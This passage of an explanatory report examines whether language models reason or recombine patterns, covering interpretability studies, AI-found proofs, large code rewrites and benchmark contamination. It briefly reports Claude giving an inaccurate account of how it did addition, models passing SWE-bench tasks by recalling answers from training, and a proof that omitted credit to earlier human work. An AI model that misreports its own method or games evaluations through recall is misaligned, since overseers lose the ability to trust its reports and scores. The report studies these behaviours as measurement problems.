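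*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, examined how such a curve develops in a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the part of the activations where the curve would later form made no difference. The curve then appeared quite suddenly, when the model began predicting line breaks accurately, and the model came to depend on the curve.

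### Planning a few words ahead

The path-finding models that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained never learned to choose their first step by working back from the goal. Some other models do a little of this backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made Claude write a different line that ended in "habit". In a test on 25 poems, the researchers switched on a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a sentence in which the word made sense, such as "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit."

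"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half the poems examined. It was unclear whether Claude hadn't planned in the other half or the method had missed the plan.

Experiments with open models show that probes alone can't establish whether a model plans its rhymes, so intervention is necessary. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes that could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models instead used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

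Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if the model's representation of a later word also affects the words before it. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model must follow with "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model was usually right, and suppressing its features for the planned word made it choose "an" less often. In rhyming couplets, though, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

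Code provides similar cases. In Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, the small model Gemma-2-2B had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python calls `x[1]` because it counts from zero. A feature for the "1" was active eight tokens early, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing it made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In another task, the model had to calculate tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), for which it used the formula

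n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6

Suppressing a feature for the "2" before the model wrote the first bracket made it switch from the formula to a different method, which also failed.

These are selected examples from 60 short tasks that the model could already solve. It chose other tokens, sometimes in the same program, only when it reached them. It also improvised the rhyme in the carrot poem, which Claude had planned in advance. So next-token training can produce some planning, but fluent code or verse isn't a reliable sign of it.

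### Arithmetic from many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do arithmetic with a general procedure or from memory. They tested four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They swapped activations between problems to find which components mattered, then narrowed these down to individual neurons, the smallest units in a layer. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for correct answers.

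Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to an even first number, or to a number in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Such a collection could produce 158 if one neuron made results from 150 to 180 more likely, another did the same for results from 140 to 165, and a third for results that end in 8. Only 158 would get a boost from all three.

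If this is how the model subtracts, disabling a rule should mainly affect the problems it applies to. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on those problems by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and usually lowered it less on other problems. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. When the model made mistakes with no neurons disabled, the rules had given the correct answer too little support, even though more rules applied, on average, to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right.

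Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies between memorising answers and carrying out a robust algorithm. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out steps. Llama3-8B treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't line up the digits as a child would. Models that process digits separately might learn a different method.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One produces a rough total, near 92. The other uses a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method people learn at school, and it gives the correct answer, but it doesn't describe what the researchers found inside the model.

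They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add by a separate process. This fits Kingsbury's description of written reasoning as "fanfic", although here Claude explained its method after giving the answer.

The rule for 6 and 9 also applies in text that doesn't look like a sum. The same feature was active in a list of scientific references, where Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the rule with the one for two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998. The reference contains no plus sign or other cue to add, so a surface pattern of that kind can't explain why the rule applied there.

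### Documents that contain answers and documents that show methods

Researchers have also studied this question by estimating how much individual training documents influence a model's answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each. For example, a model might have to give the height of the tallest mountain, or calculate (7 − 4) × 7 with the steps written out. They then ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their estimated influence on each answer.

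For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but in less influential ones.

The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a method instead. To find the slope of the line through two points, one calculates

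slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

and documents that explained this formula or implemented it in code ranked among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. The researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such connection. Some of the connection did seem to come from the way the steps were laid out.

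The sample covered only part of the training data, so it may have left out the most important documents for the mathematical questions. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, and note that the documents they did find were clearly relevant.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem. Earlier studies, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, hadn't verified that high-scoring documents had the property that mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught it. They then tested whether influence estimates could find those sentences. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact.

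A page about slopes could therefore score highly because of its notation or layout as well as its method. Ruis and colleagues ran one check, on a model they fine-tuned. Removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones, so the scores do reflect real influence. The contrast between facts and methods is probably sound, but the ranking of any single document is much less trustworthy.

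### Pattern matching, reasoning or both

A rule such as "6 and 9 give a number ending in 5" is a pattern that the model learned from examples, and also a truth of arithmetic that children learn by heart. The model's use of such rules resembles reasoning to the extent that several of them jointly determine the answer and that changing an intermediate result changes the answer in the right way. The experiments with Texas and the line breaks meet this standard. These cases are best described as both pattern recognition and reasoning, and this report classes them as recombination.

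The model recalls two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. But recall of a complete answer would not explain the output Sacramento, because the step that joins the facts also works for a state that the prompt never mentioned.

The arithmetic is a more doubtful case. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses *heuristic* more strictly, to mean a cue that helps predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. That is close to a surface pattern, but a collection of such cues can be a sound method within limits. Claude's two routes for 36 + 59 work as long as the rough total is less than five away from the true one. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, the nearest number that ends in 5, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is ten too low. Carrying the 1 avoids this error and works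 for numbers of any length.

A network can also contain a good internal model of a problem and still take shortcuts, so finding one doesn't rule out the other. A 2025 paper, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, gives the example of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its activations represent the state of the board, but it also relies on various brittle rules to predict moves.

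So far, these studies cover short tasks with a clear intermediate result, such as a state, a character count or a rhyme, and they mostly use small or older models. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the argument about Milton, an equivalent experiment would find where a model represents the location of the fatal crashes, change the represented location from the bypass to the town's streets, and test whether the model starts to recommend the lower speed limit.

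## New proofs, new algorithms and large software projects

The experiments on model internals used short tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. Unsolved problems provide a different kind of evidence, which doesn't require looking inside the model. If no one has found the answer to a problem, it can't be in the training data, so a model that solves the problem can't have recalled the answer. A model can produce text that reads like a proof by imitating surface patterns, but a proof has to be right at every step, which a program can now check.

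A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. In 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took a little under two weeks and about six billion tokens of output. Lean confirmed that the proof used only its three standard axioms. Because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, a separate program compared the theorem's wording with the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Lean's check can establish that an argument is valid but not that it is new, and Claude's proof closely followed Andrew Wiles's original.

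### Whether the answer was really unknown

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, had listed the problems as open on his website. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers with solutions he had missed. Finding them was useful, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new.

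Unpublished work is harder to rule out as a source. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on discoveries they have not yet published. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems with the help of Claude and Codex. According to The Next Web, OpenAI denied Buckmaster's account of how OpenAI's work began. Whichever account is right, the argument from novelty depends on nobody having already had the key idea, and the lack of a published answer does not show that.

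Researchers have also become more careful about verifying results. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### A better arrangement of points

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with rows and columns one unit apart, each point away from the edges has four neighbours at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so the grid has about 2n such pairs.

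Shrinking the grid gives more. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edges then has 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√1105, it has 32 partners, because 1105 is the sum of two squares in four different ways. As vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, explains, a carefully chosen spacing gives a number of pairs that grows like

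n^(1 + c / log log n)

for some constant c above zero. The added term fades to nothing as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and for almost eighty years nobody proved him right or wrong.

The conjecture is false if, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart. Even δ = 0.01 would be enough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model proved that such sets exist.

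Erdős's grid already depends on number theory, since a² + b² factorises as (a + bi)(a − bi), where i is the square root of −1. The model's proof goes much further into algebraic number theory, the study of number systems like the one made up of the numbers a + bi. It uses class field towers, which are sequences of ever larger number systems, and the theory that Golod and Shafarevich developed in the 1960s to show that some of these towers never end. Specialists already knew all of this, but the model found a new way to use it to place points in a plane and beat the grid.

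The square grid had been the benchmark for decades, and the natural project was to prove it optimal. This proof reached the opposite conclusion. A system that favoured the most familiar conclusion would have had trouble finding it. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to favour the probable answer when decoding ciphers.

People contributed more after the discovery than before it. Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* summarises the case against overstating the result, which is that mathematicians had to extract the proof from a long, messy transcript and rewrite it, and that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts failed. The rewriting affects how readable the proof is, but not where the construction came from. The number of failed attempts matters for judging how reliable the model is, but matters less for judging whether it can produce such a proof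 at all, since one valid proof shows that it can.

According to Live in the Future (2026), Bloom, who had exposed the mistake in October, was one of the outside mathematicians who signed the paper accompanying this result. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided ChatGPT to produce a complete Lean version of the proof, with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

### An algorithm for 3-SAT

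The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an algorithm that comes with a proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, which can be pictured as a puzzle with n switches, each either on or off. Every rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of all the switches obeys the rule if at least one of those named is in its given position. The task is to find out whether any setting obeys all the rules. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero, and hundreds of later papers relied on this hypothesis.

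In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that counts the settings that work in

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The exponent is n divided by something that grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so it eventually falls below δn for any fixed δ.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle of three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. Counting would be easier if the rules shared no switch, because one could count the settings for each rule separately and multiply, but both rules involve switch 2.

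The method gives each rule a score of 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not, multiplies the scores, and adds up the products for all settings. It then introduces a dial, T. In the second rule only, it replaces switch 2 with the blend

(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3

The total now depends on the dial and equals 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total also changes at a rate of −2 there. Because the total follows a straight line, we can work back from these two values to get 5 at T = 0, which is the number of solutions to the original puzzle, without counting them directly.

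Hard puzzles are too tangled to split completely at any position of the dial. OpenAI's algorithm therefore divides the switches into teams and lets rules in one team depend on summaries of another, such as how many of its switches are on. It then has to try every combination of summary values. Smaller teams need more summaries, and using fewer dial positions means calculating more rates of change, which takes a lot of computation. Dias and Lima say the paper's central technical step is the construction that limits all of this computation at once.

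Much of what surrounds that construction is older. Mathematicians had long used polynomials to count things, and reconstructing a curve from its values and slopes is a standard technique. The refutation also uses sparsification, which breaks a puzzle into many puzzles with few rules each. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, developed that technique with Francis Zane.

Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, uses a different method. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm turns the puzzle into a network in which every pair of points shares a string of bits and each point holds a table of numbers. The algorithm uses an exact sum of positive and negative terms in place of the condition that both ends of a link agree. It handles each term in whatever order takes the least computation,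 merges groups of points and repeats the process on the smaller network.

To test how new the scheme is, Majdoddin also compared it with two older families of methods, contraction trees and rank-one methods, which are both special cases of it. With up to three tables, the scheme gains nothing over rank-one methods. With four, both older families need at least N⁴ steps, where N is the number of possible strings on a link, while one round of the new scheme needs about N^3.93 with the latest bounds for matrix multiplication. The round gets below N⁴ by combining old parts, including the eight-square identity from the nineteenth century.

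Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both found their algorithms on 16 October. Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm without human input. Lean had checked OpenAI's proof by the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, but it still refutes the exponential time hypothesis.

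People did much of the work of explaining OpenAI's proof. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that three scientists spent ten days making the proof more readable before its release. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

The algorithms have no practical use. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's sharper version and found that, for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, its proof guarantees a speed-up over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Nobody could write down such a puzzle, so no test run could have suggested or confirmed the speed-up, and the only evidence for it is the proof.

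Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) have already built on that argument in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. A nondeterministic machine is an imaginary computer that always guesses right when it has a choice. They used the new algorithms to show that an ordinary machine can reproduce t steps of such a computer in 2^(O(t/√(log t))) steps, which settled a conjecture of Richard Lipton's. They cut the computation into short segments, used a theorem from 1979 to turn each into a small circuit, and tried every way the segments could fit together.

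The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) damaged older research less than the first headlines suggested. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* by Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replaces ETH with a hypothesis from 1990 that rules out only running times such as 2^(n^0.99), which the new algorithms don't achieve. Many results that relied on ETH still hold under this hypothesis in slightly weaker form.

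### How often it works

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives a better idea of how often a model fails than famous successes do. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that the release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

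That figure is hard to compare with a mathematician's record. It includes partial progress and depends on how OpenAI chose the problems, and few people would attempt 4,000 problems or publish the number they failed to solve. OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel later recommended that companies publish information about how they select tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

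OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Three out of 722 is a very low rate, but the true error rate could be higher, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts closely in a day. The Xena Project (November 2026) found that about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers had to check the rest themselves, and a wrong sign is easy to miss because the argument still looks normal.

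### Recombination and search

Someone who holds the pattern view can accept all these results and still describe them as known methods recombined by an enormous search. They would often be right about the known methods. According to Scientific American, one successful AI proof combined methods people had already tried and got a bit more out of them. The unit-distance proof and the 3-SAT algorithms also have many old parts.

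In late October, OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues found that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. Missing credit makes a proof look more original than it is, and people who know the field have to detect it because the proof checker, Lean, can't.

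The amount of search varies greatly. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, equivalent to about a century of continuous work for one agent, but most of the 4,000 problems got a single prompt. In a smaller case, Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had been working for several weeks on a problem about routes through a network when Claude Opus 4.6 solved it. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth calling the result a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

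Engineer's Codex describes the log of that session, which covers about 30 attempts. Claude tried several approaches based on symmetry, but they failed. On the fifteenth attempt, it noticed that each link in the network leads from one layer to the next, so it could treat the layers separately. A computer search then found solutions for particular sizes but no general formula. After the 25th attempt, Claude concluded that searching could not give a general construction and that it needed "pure math". The search here was small, and Claude made progress partly by recognising what searching could not do.

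Even a very large search needs something to guide it. Lean can reject an invalid step, and the model can then try again, much as a coding agent does after a failed test. But Lean only checks whether a step is valid, and most valid steps don't help, since any true statement implies endless others that have nothing to do with unit distances. If a proof had 200 steps, with ten valid options at each and only one that led to the proof, there would be 10²⁰⁰ paths, far too many for 10,000 agents to try. The model must therefore narrow the options to very few, and calling the process "search" doesn't explain how it does that.

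"Recombination" describes the results more accurately, but it rules out less than it seems to, because it also describes some admired human work. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* argued that if combining existing material doesn't count as discovery, many mathematicians should return their Fields Medals. In *Ryan Williams strikes again*, Aaronson admiringly attributes the successes of Williams, a leading complexity theorist, to finding surprising algorithms, or borrowing them from other people, and combining them cleverly with long-established theorems.

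The stricter test is whether a model uses a method that its training data lacked, and the result depends on what counts as a part. Anthropic's algorithm passes if the parts are whole methods, such as contraction trees, because it does better than any method of that kind can. It fails if the parts are identities and definitions, but nearly all human mathematics fails by that standard too. Anyone who claims that these models only repeat familiar patterns has to define "pattern" so that people do more than repeat them, and these proofs make such a definition harder to find.

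### What people still do differently

The differences are real, though they don't all concern intelligence. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo says that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind the solution, which is often more valuable than the solution itself. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen similarly complains that another OpenAI proof explained routine preliminaries at length but introduced the crucial step, a way of aligning a set of quantum states, as if it were obvious. Yuen wasn't sure how original the calculations were and asked whether any experts found them familiar.

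A proof can be valid and badly explained, so this is a flaw in the model's writing more than in its mathematics. It also makes the model's originality harder to assess. Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, which is a reason not to rely on the model's explanation of where an idea came from.

A problem's reputation also affects whether people work on it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that once a problem is known to be hard, experts and students may spend less time on it. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If he is right, people could have made some of the AI discoveries themselves but hadn't looked in the right place, perhaps because few mathematicians would spend years trying to disprove something their colleagues believed. That would make the results less impressive as reasoning, but they still wouldn't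 be examples of recall.

The problems came from people. Erdős asked about unit distances, and Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis that the models refuted. But models can sometimes notice an unplanned result. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude found something new about the Riemann zeta function while working on an assigned task. It downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. The person supervising mostly sent encouraging messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped Claude get past its early doubts about making progress.

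The division of labour between people and AI may be changing. According to Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao in June described a future in which people do the creative parts of large projects and AI does most of the technical work. Four months later, Impagliazzo told his interviewer that AI would probably do most of the solving and people would verify and explain, at least until the following year.

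### Half a million lines of code

Large software projects rarely need a new idea, but they require a very large number of small decisions to be consistent with each other. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, with one engineer supervising Claude.

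GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a team a year or two.

By comparison, *E2E-SWE* gave models only a specification to work from, and even the best model failed about a third of the tasks. Bun is about seventy times as long as the typical original program in those tasks. The projects differ in many ways, including the time and supervision available, but an existing program clearly makes a rewrite easier.

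The old program already specifies the details. The owner of the rental flats may never have told anyone whether the long-stay discount begins at exactly seven nights, but the old code contains `>=`, which a translator can copy. Someone starting from a vague description has to ask or guess. The old program also provides an almost unlimited supply of tests, because one can run both versions on any input and compare the results.

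These comparisons catch mistakes that come from copying too literally. Suppose an agent translates the `mean_price` function from Python to Rust and keeps the expression `paid / days`. For 500 / 3, Python gives about 166.67, but Rust gives 166 because it drops the fraction when dividing one whole number by another. The earlier example of 600 euros for ten nights would miss this error, since it gives 60 in both languages, but a three-night stay for 500 euros would reveal it. Rust's compiler gives further feedback by rejecting many unsafe uses of memory that a Zig compiler would allow.

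When a model rewrites a program in another language, it can copy decisions from the original, which it has in front of it and doesn't need to recall from training. It still has to express those decisions under the new language's rules and find its own errors, which are two of the three abilities in the working definition of intelligence. The third, solving unfamiliar cases, matters less because somebody has already solved the problem in the original language. A researcher could measure how much the old program and the tests each help by giving the same agent only the program, only the tests, or both.

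People also decide what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. Sumner and the GitHub engineer both knew what their finished programs had to do.

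Comparing a translated program with the original shows only whether the two behave the same way, so it can't reveal an error they share. If the rental business had been using the faulty function that averages nightly rates, a faithful translation would also return 75 euros instead of 60, and every comparison between the two versions would pass.

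## How to judge a model's capability from its output

Programming benchmarks work much like those comparisons between an old program and its translation, since code counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. The score is wrong if the tests are faulty or the model has already seen the answers. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies used from August 2024 as a standard measure of their models' programming ability.

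### Two benchmarks that OpenAI recommended and then dropped

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. In each, the model gets a description of a bug and the project's code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) noted that an experienced engineer could make about 90% of the fixes in under an hour, and that nearly half the tasks came from a single project, the web framework Django. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

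OpenAI reported more faults in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), so even if the other 362 tasks in the benchmark were all sound, 16.4% of the whole would be seriously flawed.

In one task, the tests import the function `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. A test that imports `average_rate` would likewise reject `mean_price`, although the two booking functions always return the same result. In another task, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three.

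GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of the Django tasks required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and included a guess that Django had added it in version 4.1 or 4.2. Django added it in 4.1. Someone working only from the description would have had no reason to choose that name, so it almost certainly came from the model's training data.

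OpenAI then had GPT-5, which could see the solutions, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could recite the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected lines and their position in the file. This questioning shows what a model can recall, but not how often recall helps it pass, which OpenAI did not estimate. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence that recall helps, because the model recalled the name while solving the task in the normal way.

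OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

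A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks in the benchmark were sound by the first count and 482 by the second. At least 56 of its passes, and perhaps more than 100, were therefore on tasks that the reviewers considered broken. Some of these tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement correctly. Recall is a less likely explanation than it was for the older benchmark, because OpenAI had found much less of it in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix.

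### How far a score can be wrong

Suppose a model knows a share k of a benchmark's answers from training and gets a share a of those items right. If it gets a share x of the new items right, its overall score is

S = ka + (1 − k)x

Rearranging this gives its score on the new items:

x = (S − ka) / (1 − k)

Suppose a model scores 80% overall, half the items are already known to it, and it answers 95% of those correctly. Its score on new items is then (0.80 − 0.475) / 0.5, or 65%. If only a quarter of the items were known, it would be 75%, and if three quarters were known, 35%. The same overall score can therefore reflect very different abilities, and usually nobody outside the company knows what share of the items the model already knew.

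Faulty tests can make a model's score too low. If 20 of 100 tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, a model that passes 64 tasks scores 64%, although it solved 80% of the tasks it could pass. Recalled solutions can inflate scores on the same benchmark, and the two errors may have partly cancelled out in SWE-bench Verified. But a model can recall a lot without gaining much. In *E2E-SWE*, leaving out the tasks with the most copying would lower Claude Opus 5's solve rate by only about one point.

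Testing a model without tools can hide far more of its ability than a faulty test does. GPT-5.4 solved only a handful of the problems in unfamiliar programming languages until it could run its own code, when it solved nearly all of them. Even when every model has tools, the software around a model affects its score. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, while its developer reported 57.6% with different software.

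### Intelligence as efficient learning

All these scores measure skill at a task. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or program it in by hand. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Two programmers with the same background may be equally good at writing Brainfuck. If one learned it from the documentation in an afternoon and the other needed a year of lessons, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

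Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this idea to puzzles that require very little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In the third version, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, the solver explores small games without instructions and must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

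The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the third test scores each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human move count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 moves and the model needed 20, the model scores 25%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower the model's score.

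GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, which Chollet called a "surprising and important" increase (quoted in Willison, 2024). By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Scores also rose quickly in a contest for programs that run without internet access, where the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 went from 24% in 2025 to the 91.25% that the winning team announced in Gerer's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

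On ARC-AGI-3, results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The scores below come from The Decoder, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

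| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

### What the ARC scores measure

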